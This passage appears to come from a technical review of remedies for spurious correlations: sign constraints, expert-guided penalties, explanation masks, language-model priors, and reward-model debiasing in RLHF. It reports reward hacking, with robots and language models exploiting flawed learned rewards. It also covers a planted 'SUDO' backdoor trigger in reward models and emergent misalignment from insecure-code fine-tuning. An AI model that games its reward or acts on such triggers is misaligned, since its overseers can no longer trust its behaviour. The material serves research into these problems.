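Hard constraints rule out some weights entirely. The estate agent might require the weight on floor area to be positive, since a larger flat shouldn't cost less if everything else is equal.

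When an irrelevant feature is fitted on its own, its weight is negative by chance in half of all samples. If the developer rules out negative weights, the negative estimates become zero and the positive ones stay the same. This halves the expected squared weight, from 0.001 to 0.0005 with 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1.

Sign constraints help much more when there are nearly as many features as examples. In the earlier case of 1,000 examples and 900 irrelevant features, the squared chance weights summed to 9.1 without a penalty and 1.1 with a ridge penalty of λ = 100. With sign constraints, about half of the features get a weight of zero, and the fit behaves roughly as if only 450 were present. A standard large-sample formula then gives a sum of 450/(1,000 − 450), or about 0.82.

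Sign constraints can work even with more features than examples. Meinshausen (2012), in *Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression*, proves that the total absolute error in the weights is at most proportional to sσ√(ln p / n), where s is the number of features with real effects. The proof's main condition is easiest to meet when features with the same required sign are positively correlated. Without constraints, a model can fit noise by giving two similar features large weights of opposite sign, which nearly cancel and leave only the small difference between the features. Requiring both weights to be positive prevents this. The proof also requires the real effects to be large enough and not too hard to separate from one another.

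Meinshausen's example is a network, such as a system of water pipes, where the developer measures losses at the end points and wants to know where they started. Losses can't be negative. In one simulated network, 22 measurements were enough to find the two leaking points among 78 candidates. Across 1,000 simulations, adding a lasso-style limit to the sign constraint generally made the results worse. *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (2012) also finds that the sign constraint alone can be enough under suitable conditions, and *Oracle inequalities for sign constrained generalized linear models* (2017) studies the constraint in a wider family of models that includes logistic regression.

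The equivalent for curves is a monotonic constraint, which prevents the output from falling as the feature rises. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk of death dropped after age 100, probably by chance. Suppose 12 of 40 patients aged 95 to 100 died, and 2 of 10 patients over 100. A curve that can't fall with age has to pool the two groups and predict 28 per cent for both. The constraint would remove the drop even if it were real, and it would leave the suspicious jumps at 67 and 86 because they are increases.

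The third kind of constraint bans a feature by deleting it or fixing its weight at zero. Banning irrelevant features also reduces the chance weights of the remaining ones. If the developer could identify and delete 500 of the 900 irrelevant features, the sum of squared chance weights would fall from 9.1 to about 0.67.

All three constraints can also block a systematic cue if the developer knows about it. For instance, preventing asthma from lowering the predicted risk of death would have set its weight to zero in the pneumonia model. But a sign constraint does not block a cue whose weight already has the expected sign.

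### The EYE penalty

Experts can often name some features that matter without knowing all of them or the size of their effects. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, designed a penalty for this situation called EYE, for "expert yielded estimates". Let A be the sum of the absolute weights of the features that are not on the experts' list, and B the square root of the sum of the squared weights of those that are. The penalty is

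EYE = A + √(A² + B²)

If no features are on the list, the penalty is 2A, which is a lasso. If all features are on the list, the penalty is B, which shrinks weights much as ridge does.

The penalty mainly affects correlated features. Suppose two features are identical in the data, so that only the sum of their weights matters, and the best sum is 1. If only one is on the list, the penalty is 1 when that feature gets all the weight, 0.5 + √0.5 (about 1.21) when the two share it equally, and 2 when the unlisted feature gets it all. The model therefore uses the listed feature. If both are on the list, an equal split has the lowest penalty, about 0.71, so both stay in the model.

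Doubling all the weights doubles the EYE penalty. This avoids a problem with the simpler method of using a squared penalty for listed features and an absolute penalty for the others, where the squared penalty grows faster. With penalties of ½w² and |w|, a weight of 0.1 has a smaller penalty on the listed feature, but a weight of 10 has a penalty of 50 there and only 10 on the unlisted one. At weights that large, training would favor the feature that experts hadn't named.

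Wang and colleagues tested EYE on two hospital tasks. The first was predicting infections with the bacterium *Clostridium difficile* from 4,739 features of 143,602 hospital stays. Experts had listed 264 of these features as known risk factors. The second was predicting deaths in intensive care from 130 features of 4,000 patients, with 16 features listed as known risk factors. In the table, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Agreement measures how highly the model's weights rank the listed features, with a maximum of 1.

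| Method | Infection: accuracy | Infection: agreement | Death: accuracy | Death: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.753 | 0.204 | 0.815 | 0.671 |
| Lasso | 0.760 | 0.032 | 0.823 | 0.131 |
| Listed features only | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 | 1 |
| EYE with a random list | 0.748 | 0.031 | 0.792 | 0.589 |

EYE agreed with the experts much more than the lasso did, partly because its penalty rewards agreement, and it lost little accuracy. The accuracy figures come from the same hospitals as the training data, so they don't show whether the model would do better elsewhere. A random list of features did little harm on the infection task, which suggests that a soft penalty lets the data override a bad list. On the other task, the random list still produced high agreement, perhaps because listed and unlisted features were strongly correlated.

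Neither test separated chance correlations from systematic ones. In his dissertation, *Using Expert Interpretation and Reasoning to Guide Model Selection in Machine Learning*, Wang (2022) gives both small samples and samples without enough variety as reasons why models rely on proxies. EYE can help in either case when a listed feature carries the same information as the bad one. But it applies little more than a lasso penalty to an irrelevant feature unrelated to anything on the list.

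### From features to concepts

Experts can name the important concepts in a photograph, such as the colour of a bird's beak, but they can't list the important pixels. *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) applies EYE to these concepts. One network predicts the known concepts from the image, and another learns whatever else it can. A final linear layer combines their outputs, and the EYE penalty treats the known concepts as the listed features. The developer uses the strongest penalty that doesn't significantly reduce accuracy on validation data.

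The method assumes that changing the cue does not change the concepts, and that the cue adds nothing to the prediction once the concepts are known. A developer can't check either assumption without knowing what the cue is.

In a test with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, the researchers varied the amount of noise in each image according to the bird's concepts, which made the noise a systematic cue to the species. The table gives the percentage of birds each model identified correctly.

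| Model | Test images with the cue | Test images without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7 | 55.8 |
| Known concepts only | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| Both, no EYE penalty | 76.0 | 69.7 |
| Both, with EYE penalty | 76.0 | 75.2 |

The model with the penalty kept its accuracy when the cue disappeared. It did better than a model that used only the known concepts because it could also learn others. It still beat the standard network when the researchers replaced many of the concepts with random noise.

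A second test used chest X-ray data in which the researchers made fluid in the lungs more common among male patients. They had no labelled concepts, so they used the internal features of a network trained to detect enlarged hearts instead. Every method lost accuracy as the link between sex and disease weakened and then reversed. The EYE version generally did best, though Wang's dissertation reports that using the concepts alone did better when the test data differed greatly from the training data. Both experiments tested only systematic cues.

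### Penalties on explanations

A developer can also tell a network what to ignore in each example. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have an expert mark the irrelevant parts of an input with a mask, where Aₙd is 1 if feature d is irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise. The training loss is

L = prediction error + λ₁ Σₙ Σd (Aₙd × ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ ln ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The derivative measures how much the log probabilities of the classes k change when the feature changes slightly, so the middle term penalizes sensitivity to features inside the masked region. The last term is an ordinary ridge penalty on the network's parameters θ. In a linear model, the method reduces to a ridge penalty on the masked features, as Wang and colleagues point out in their paper on EYE. Ross and colleagues chose to penalize the use of masked features rather than delete them because experts'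 masks may be imprecise.

They tried it on small artificial images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and the other about the top row. The network always learned the corner rule, but it learned the top-row rule when they masked the corners. This took masks on about 1,000 images, or 5 per cent of the data, though 50 masked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

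Another test used images of handwritten digits with a grey square added in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training images right but only 55 per cent of the test images, compared with 96 per cent on digits without squares. Ross and colleagues report that the penalty overcame the problem.

However, the penalty acts only at the training examples, so a network can be insensitive to the masked region there and still respond to it at inputs between them. Heo, Piratla and colleagues showed in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) that preventing this with the gradient penalty alone requires strongly smoothing the whole model, which can reduce its accuracy. They instead searched during training for the change to the masked region that most damaged the prediction, and trained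 the network to give the right label despite that change.

Adding random noise to masked features during training is less effective when many of them reveal the label. Suppose D masked features each equal the label, and one core feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds noise of variance 1 to the masked features, a linear model gives each a weight of 1/(D + K) and the core feature a weight of K/(D + K). With K = 10 and D = 90, the masked features still get 90 per cent of the total weight, because averaging them removes most of the added noise.

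Heo and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. The table gives accuracy on the worst-affected group, in per cent.

| Training method | Digits beside a decoy | Plant leaves | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Worst-case alterations | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

All the cues were systematic: a decoy that filled half the image, the background behind the leaf, and coloured patches beside harmless skin lesions. The plant test replaced the background with a uniform colour, so it favoured any method that ignored the background. On the skin images, combined training raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9 to 69.6 per cent but lowered it on cancers from 79.6 to 70.4 per cent, a trade-off that a clinic might not accept.

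Blunk, Penzel and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Debiasing*, tried to increase the use of good features as well as reduce the use of bad ones. They measure each feature's influence cᵢ on the predictions and minimise

L + λ(Σ |cᵢ| over discouraged features − Σ |cᵢ| over encouraged features)

Blunk and colleagues also tested squared-type norms instead of absolute values. On coloured digits, where colour predicted the training label better than shape did, discouraging colour raised test accuracy from 0.58 to 0.70. The best possible accuracy from shape alone was 0.75. Encouraging a feature was riskier, because a model can keep lowering this loss by increasing that feature's influence. With one unbounded measure of influence, the mean squared error in a simple regression rose from zero to 45.5 at λ = 0.01 and to more than nine million at λ = 1. With a bounded measure, it was only 0.005 at λ = 1.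 They found the results very sensitive to λ in general.

### Priors from language models

Writing priors for thousands of features takes experts a long time, so researchers have started to ask language models for them. *AutoElicit* (2024) has a model act as an expert and supply a prior for each weight. These priors improved predictions when there were few labelled examples. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) found that models could suggest the right direction for different effects, but their moderately informative priors were often too confident.

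Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested such priors more strictly. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and a smaller Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for a mean and standard deviation for each weight, and compared these priors with the best of several ordinary priors centred on zero. To rule out memorised data, they used 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after the model's training. The Google model's prior reduced the typical prediction error by 5.8 per cent with 20 training examples, but the advantage had disappeared by 100 examples.

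They then tested the Google model on 18 other problems chosen by a fixed rule. With 20 examples, its priors clearly helped on six, by 1.7 to 7.4 per cent, and hurt on four, by 8.8 to 57 per cent. The differences on the other eight were small. Two of the four failures involved synthetic data whose descriptions didn't match how the data had been generated.

The models predicted the signs of effects better than their sizes. Zou and Liu invented three problems based on formulas from physics and economics, without showing the model the formulas. The model gave every relevant feature the right sign and every irrelevant feature a mean of exactly zero, but it got the sizes wrong. Developers need to know which features should have no effect to guard against chance correlations, though three textbook formulas are an easy test of that knowledge.

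The models' stated uncertainty was unreliable. Depending on the problem, their 95 per cent intervals contained between 10 and 100 per cent of the true weights. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer, and errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased questions and different companies' models. Much of this shared error arose because the models described each feature's effect on its own, whereas a regression weight measures a feature's effect with the other features held fixed.

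Skinner and colleagues ask for less. In their method, a language model only scores each feature's importance from 1 to 5, and the scores set the probability that a feature belongs in a spike-and-slab model:

θⱼ = s × wⱼ^η / (average of w^η over all features)

Here wⱼ is the score, s is the expected share of real features, and η controls how much the scores matter. With η = 1, a feature with a score of 5 is five times as likely to belong as one with a score of 1. With η = 2, it is 25 times as likely, and with η = 0 the scores have no effect. The method learns η from the data, starting with a prior probability of one half that η is zero.

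On the heart-surgery records, scores from GPT-5.2 lowered the spike-and-slab model's error in all five groups, by 5 per cent on average. Asking GPT-5.2 for the probabilities directly raised the error in all five. But the spike-and-slab lasso, without help from a language model, did better than the spike-and-slab model with GPT-5.2's scores in four of the five groups.

Skinner and colleagues also simulated bad advice, using 1,000 features of which only 20 had real effects. They compared their method with LLM-Lasso, which divides each feature's lasso penalty by a power of its score. When the scores were mediocre, LLM-Lasso's error in the weights was up to 1.64 times that of an ordinary lasso. With 100 examples, it selected 35.6 per cent of the features that had a score of 5 but no real effect. Cross-validation was supposed to reduce the influence of unhelpful scores, but it often failed to.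 The spike-and-slab version did about as well with random scores as with none.

Language models can also choose features without fitting anything. Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) found in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* that standard statistical methods generally chose better features than Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Compared with anonymous names, meaningful feature names raised R² by 0.196 on average on regression tasks but helped very little on classification tasks.

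### When the knowledge is wrong or incomplete

How much harm a wrong prior does depends on how confident it is. Zou and Liu give an exact condition for uncorrelated, standardised features. If the prior for a weight has variance τ² and its mean is wrong by δ, it gives a smaller expected squared error than least squares when

n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

Suppose σ = 1 and the prior mean is wrong by 0.3. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.1, the prior helps only up to 14 examples, and at 100 examples its expected squared error is 2.5 times that of least squares. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the prior helps at every sample size. Since language models' stated uncertainty is unreliable, Zou and Liu recommend choosing the prior's width from the data, or mixing the prior with a weak one according to how well each fits the data. The mixture stayed within 7.5 per cent of the best choice in every external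 test.

More data eventually corrects a wrong prior of this kind, but it can't correct a wrong hard constraint. If a core feature has a true weight of 1 and the developer requires the weight to be zero or negative, training sets it to zero no matter how many examples there are. A cue that has a correlation of 0.8 with that feature then gets a weight of 0.8, so a constraint with the wrong sign can make the model rely on a cue, which constraints are meant to prevent.

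A correct ban can fail too, because other features can stand in for the banned one. If one remaining feature has a correlation of 0.8 with it, the model can recover 64 per cent of the banned feature's variance. Two such features with independent errors recover 78 per cent, and ten recover 95 per cent. This matters most for systematic cues, because many other features correlate with them. But a proxy can also share part of a chance correlation. If a banned feature had a chance correlation of 0.34 with the outcome in 100 examples, a proxy with a correlation of 0.8 with that feature would typically correlate with the outcome at about 0.27. The proxy would still rank among the ten or so strongest of 1,000 irrelevant features.

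Bans and masks also cover only the features someone thought to list. Of the 2,000 rare, irrelevant words in the film reviews, about 500 appear in only one kind of review. A developer who bans 200 of the 2,000 without knowing which are one-sided leaves about 450 of those 500 unbanned. A sparse prior on every unlisted word is a better defence, because nobody has to identify the one-sided words.

The opposite policy, allowing only features that experts have named, loses useful information. On the infection task, it reduced accuracy from about 0.75 to 0.60. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues give an example from lung disease, where a network learned to use a narrowed windpipe known as a sabre-sheath trachea. The sign is relevant, but most clinicians asked to list useful features would probably leave it out.

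Comparing a prior with the data can reveal some mistakes, but not those they share. Zou and Liu warn that a language model's priors on house prices or health may reflect historical discrimination or proxies for protected attributes such as race. If the training data contain the same pattern, the prior will fit them well, and a method that relies more on priors that fit better will rely on this one.

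## Reward models and fine-tuned language models

Most of the remedies so far aim to lower a model's average error on whatever inputs it receives. A reward model, however, scores the answers of a second AI system, which developers train to produce high-scoring answers. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in effect searches for answers whose features have the highest total weight in the reward model, including any weights that arose by chance.

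### From comparisons to weights

People find it hard to score answers on a consistent scale, so developers usually ask them which of two answers is better. The Bradley–Terry formula links these choices to a reward r:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the reward is linear, r = w · x, then r(A) − r(B) = w · (x_A − x_B), and the fit is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Most reward models for language have this linear form in their final layer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical design, in which x is the internal vector that a language model computes for a prompt and answer, and a single linear layer turns x into a reward.

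Any feature with the same value in both answers cancels out, so a phrase gets its weight only from pairs in which just one answer contains it. If there are n such pairs and the chosen answer has the phrase in k of them, the best weight for the phrase on its own is ln(k/(n − k)).

Suppose an irrelevant phrase appears in only one of the two answers in ten of 10,000 comparisons, and by luck the chosen answer has it in seven of those ten. The phrase's weight is then ln(7/3), or 0.85, and the model gives an answer with the phrase a 70 per cent chance of beating an otherwise identical answer without it. An imbalance at least that large in the phrase's favour happens about one time in six. If only three pairs differ in this way, the phrase is in all three chosen answers or all three rejected ones one time in four. In that case it has no finite best weight, like the rare word in the film reviews.

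### What optimisation does to chance weights

The effect of optimisation is easiest to calculate when the reward is fitted by least squares to scored answers instead of comparisons. Suppose a developer has 1,000 scored answers with a noise variance of 1. One real feature has a true weight of 1, another 500 features are irrelevant, and all the features are independent with variance 1. The earlier variance formula gives a typical chance weight of about 0.045, less than a twentieth of the real weight. But the squares of the 500 chance weights sum to about 1, the same as the square of the real weight.

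The fastest way to raise the predicted reward is to change every feature in proportion to its weight. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the prediction by the length of the weight vector, √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. The true reward rises only by the distance moved along the real feature, 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other half of the predicted gain comes from tiny changes to 500 irrelevant features, which don't affect the true reward. The table shows how the gap depends on the number of irrelevant features.

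| Irrelevant features | Predicted gain from a unit step | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 900 | 3.2 | 0.31 |

Selecting answers has the same effect as changing them. If the developer draws 100 answers at random and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, that answer's predicted reward is on average about 3.5 above the mean, but its true reward is only about 1.8 above.

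A ridge penalty corrects the exaggeration. With 500 irrelevant features and the best penalty, λ = 500, the predicted and true gains are both about 0.77. But the true gain is barely higher than without the penalty, and a unit step along the real feature alone would gain 1. Increasing the data to 10,000 examples works better, giving a predicted gain of 1.03 and a true gain of 0.97 with no penalty.

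In this example the true reward keeps rising, but more slowly than the predicted reward. Real answers can get worse, because a phrase that is harmless once becomes a defect when it is repeated throughout the answer. Suppose the true reward also falls by 0.05 times the squared distance moved along the irrelevant features. It then peaks after a step of about 14. After a step of 28 it is back to its starting value, while the predicted gain has reached 40.

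Testing the model on held-out data would give some warning of these problems. Its average squared error is about 0.5 on the training answers and about 2 on new ones. The true weights would have an error of 1 on the new answers.

### High test accuracy and poor behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration of a failure that held-out data did not reveal, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their three simulated robot tasks were moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They mixed random actions into an expert robot's behaviour to get movements of varying quality, and used each task's known true reward to label comparisons between pairs of movements automatically. They then fitted a small neural network to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry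 formula, trained a new robot to maximise the learned reward, and judged the result by the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failing robots received higher learned rewards than the successful ones (45.0 versus 3.4 in Reacher), so the fault was in the rewards, not the robots' training.

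Most of the errors were systematic. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance from spoon to mouth predicted the true reward about as well as the absolute distance. The learned reward relied on the signed distance, so the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. Training on more movements from the same source would not have corrected this. The scratching robot made a similar mistake.

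Limited data may explain part of the Reacher result. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement, but the reward model also received joint angles and angular velocities, which Tien and colleagues call distractors. High speed was associated with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the trained arm folded up and spun. The robot did worse as the model received more distractors. Removing them also slightly raised the model's accuracy on validation and test comparisons, which suggests that some of the distractors' weights came from chance correlations.

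The sample was also smaller than it looks. The largest training set had 52,326 comparisons, exactly the number of pairs that 324 movements can form. Across 324 independent movements, an irrelevant feature's correlation with the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a slight correlation between speed and reward could be real or due to chance.

Errors in the labels worsened behaviour without lowering test accuracy. One set of reward models reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on validation comparisons but still produced worse behaviour than models trained on less data, which reached 98.5 per cent. Missing information also worsened behaviour. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward worked, the robot succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time. When the reward model could not observe the food, success fell to 4.0 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled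 the food. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for straying from the training data, but the robot exploited the penalty too and did even worse.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid-world tasks with built-in systematic correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. When the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, the water becomes calm there. A reward model may therefore learn to value calm water, which the agent can get by standing still anywhere.

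Chen and colleagues' remedy selects the comparisons expected to most reduce uncertainty about the reward, and arranges the recordings in a complete ranking. On a task with a barrier of lava, it raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7. They ran each method only five times and describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The method chooses among existing recordings, so it needs some in which the correlation does not hold.

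### Length, flattery and ties

The best-known faults of reward models for language are that they favor long answers and answers that agree with the user. Both faults are mostly systematic rather than due to chance, because length and agreement help predict which answers people choose.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) build on an earlier theory of why such reliance can persist even with unlimited data. The theory covers direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In this theory, reliance can arise because a cue differs on average between chosen and rejected answers, or because it correlates with the core features and shares their predictive power. Both are properties of the data source, so more comparisons from it do not remove them. They cause reliance when the core features do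 not exactly account for the choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. If the core features did, unlimited data would reduce the cue's weight to zero.

The remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in the cue, with each answer equally likely to count as the winner. If m is the difference between the rewards of the two answers, the average loss on a tie is

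½ ln(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ ln(1 + e^m)

This is lowest at m = 0, so training on ties pushes the cue's weight towards zero. Ties would also reduce a chance weight if the developer knew which phrase to vary. In the earlier example, the phrase was in the chosen answer in seven of the ten pairs. Adding 90 evenly split ties that differ only in the phrase would make that 52 out of 100 and lower the weight from 0.85 to 0.08.

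Training on ties takes computing time, and some ties are more useful than others. A tie's effect on training is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the rewards the model gives the two answers, so the model learns nothing from a tie if it already rewards both equally. Moya and colleagues therefore train once on the ordinary comparisons, calculate m for every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest absolute values. They prove that this is the best way to choose ties using only m, as long as the total weight of the ties is small and the differences between tied answers follow a normal distribution that matches the original data.

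They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, with two planted cues. In one task, the model recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating matter, while seven other fields, such as the building's age, are correlated with better hotels in training and worse ones in the test. In the other task, the model has to prefer the safer of two answers, which usually has more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy with 500 selected ties was 92.1 per cent on hotels and 68.4 per cent on emojis, compared with 74.6 and 59.3 per cent with 500 random ties.

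To make the ties, the researchers had to know the cue and change it without changing the quality of the answer. Removing emojis is easy, but shortening an answer without making it less helpful is harder. Moya and colleagues leave constructing reliable ties for natural data as an open problem.

### Separating causes from cues inside the reward model

Other methods try to separate the part of the reward model's internal vector that matters for quality from the part that does not. Yang and colleagues train an encoder to split the vector in two and compute the reward only from the part they call causal. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold. A second predictor is trained to recover people's choices from the non-causal part, and the encoder is trained to make it fail. Another loss term requires the two parts together to reconstruct the original vector.

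They compared this with a standard reward model, building both on a language model with seven billion parameters. On dialogue data from new sources, their model's accuracy on comparisons was 62.3 per cent, against 59.7 per cent for the standard model. On new mathematics data, it was 85.6 per cent against 83.0 per cent. Their model's average reward for correct mathematical solutions hardly changed with length, whereas the standard model and the other baselines tended to give longer ones lower rewards, the opposite of the usual length bias.

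For flattery, they put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80 per cent of the chosen answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. Among pairs where only one answer has the phrase, the chosen answer has it 16 times out of 17, so a model using only this feature would give it a weight of ln 16, or about 2.8. On test data where the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected answers, the standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than without the planted phrase, and the factored model's was 1.7 points lower.

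It is not obvious why the method works so well here, because nothing in its objective identifies the phrase as non-causal. The phrase predicts the choices in training, and the encoder learns to remove from the non-causal part whatever predicts them, so the phrase should end up in the causal part or in neither. The limit on information may keep it out of the causal part, in which case the method is partly a form of regularisation.

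The same paper shows that a reward model's test accuracy can be a poor guide to the results of optimising against it. InfoRM, another reward model with an information limit, ranked mathematical answers with 66.1 per cent accuracy, close to the standard model's 67.9 per cent. After RLHF, the language model trained on InfoRM's scores solved 48.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 67.8 per cent for the one trained on the standard model's scores. InfoRM's predicted rewards did not reflect this collapse in performance.

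*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which spurious factors can provably be separated from the others. If the developer can label the cue, for example by recording each answer's length, the method looks for the largest set of hidden factors that are independent of that label. The proof requires the distribution of the remaining factors to change enough as the label changes. When the label is length, the method treats any aspect of quality that varies with length as spurious.

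A second theorem requires several labellers with different tastes instead of a label for the cue. It assumes that every labeller cares about all the core factors and that no spurious factor influences every labeller. The second assumption is hard to meet for length and flattery, which may well sway everyone.

The experiments covered only the case with a label. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy across test data that departed from the training correlation to different degrees.

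| Reward model | Planted agreement ("Yes, you are right.") | Planted topic in shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47% | 31% |
| Penalty for depending on the cue | 54% | 34% |
| Ng and colleagues | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The improvement over the standard model is large, particularly for the topic cue, but 60 per cent is still not far above guessing.

### Editing a trained reward model

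A developer who already has a reward model may prefer to edit it. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with the sparse autoencoders described earlier. The researchers had a language model write 500 pairs of identically worded answers, one with headings, lists and bold type and the other in plain text. They ranked the autoencoder features by how strongly and consistently the formatting raised them, then set the top ten to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

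They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons with three levels of difficulty. On the hard level, where the wrong answer has the better formatting, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy level, where formatting favours the right answer, and by 1.0 point where both answers have the same format. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the models relied less on formatting.

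A cruder edit subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain activations. On one model, it raised accuracy on hard examples from 47.3 to 81.5 per cent but lowered accuracy on easy examples from 88.9 to 20.8 per cent, which suggests the edit reversed the bias instead of removing it.

The top-ranked features are unlikely to be chance picks, because formatting is a systematic cue and these features respond to recognisable symbols such as the asterisks around bold text. Their effect varies between models. When Sun and colleagues applied features found on one reward model to another, Tulu, its hard accuracy rose from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent, but its overall accuracy fell from 66.5 to 60.0 per cent.

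*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies the same tool to changes that reverse a model's preference without altering the meaning of the answers. One of these changes is adding a trigger word, such as "SUDO", that an attacker planted through the training data. This is a deliberate version of the rare-word problem. The method needs pairs of normal and altered inputs to find the responsible features, so someone must already know the trigger.

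### Discovering unknown cues

*UNMASK*, the text-testing method described earlier, can search for candidate cues automatically. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as short code that returns true or false. The method tests whether each pattern is associated with the labels on one part of the data, corrects for the number of tests, and repeats the test on the other part to screen out chance matches.

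The search found strong patterns in five of the six subsets of RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences. In the safety subset, answers containing an apologetic refusal had 161 times higher odds of being the chosen answer. Long and heavily formatted answers tended to be the rejected ones in the Focus subset. Length also predicted the label in a subset designed to be neutral, and markdown headers predicted it in the factual accuracy subset. In the sixth subset, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, the search kept none of the 95 candidate patterns.

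These are patterns in the data, and the researchers did not test whether any reward model uses them. Even a strong pattern may not affect a model. In their experiments on another task, with a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, a pattern that raised the odds of a label tenfold had no confirmed effect on either of two classifiers. A replicated pattern may also be legitimate. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so an apology in the safety subset may accompany the behaviour that people wanted.

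### Reading an unwanted direction from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also teach a language model something its developers didn't intend. In one well-known case, a coding model trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a systematic correlation in the training examples. The prompt used to generate them asked for code written as a malicious programmer would write it, so every example taught the model that persona along with the task. The same kind of code did not have this effect when the prompt had an educational purpose.

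Their method, GRASP, looks for the persona in the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. For each layer, this change is a table of numbers. Its top pair of singular vectors, u and v, gives the one output direction and one input direction that together account for most of it. The method takes this pair to be the unwanted trait, which rests on three assumptions:

- The trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, though not equally hard.
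- The task is varied enough to spread its effect over many directions.
- The trait's average push is much stronger than the task's.

If the trait's push is a times as strong as the task's and the task is spread evenly over r directions, the match between the identified and true directions is at least 1 − 2/(a√r), minus a sampling error that shrinks with more examples. A perfect match is 1. Ignoring sampling error, the bound is 0.92 when a = 5 and r = 25, but it falls to 0, which guarantees no match, when a = 1 and r = 4.

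The developer then discards the fine-tuned weights and starts again from the original model. At each step, training removes from the gradient g the part that lies along the identified direction:

g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ

The model keeps whatever it had already learned about the trait but cannot come to rely more on the trait in that direction. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the corrected version.

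| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behaviour: ordinary, corrected | Task score: ordinary, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0%, 0.0% of coherent answers misaligned | 93.9%, 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7%, 0.5% of coherent answers misaligned | 2.28, 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | 0.473, 0.397 probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.77, 0.99 out of 5 |

For the first two tasks, the score measures how well the model learned to write the insecure code or bad advice in its training data. In the third result, the correction only partly repaired the model. Before any fine-tuning, that model had a 0.336 probability of a right-leaning answer and scored 1.69 for the content of its financial advice. The corrected version was still worse than this on both measures.

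Like whitening, GRASP needs no labels for the cue but relies on an assumption about which directions are spurious. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose data sets where their assumptions were plausible, and they recommend inspecting the direction before removing it. If the task itself caused the largest change, the method would block the most important part of what the developer wanted the model to learn.

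The correction is also unsuited to chance correlations. A phrase that happened to appear in a few good answers affects only those examples, and hundreds of such matches push the weights in many different directions. In the theory behind GRASP, these chance correlations are part of the sampling noise. The correction removes only one direction per layer, so it leaves nearly all of that noise in the weights.
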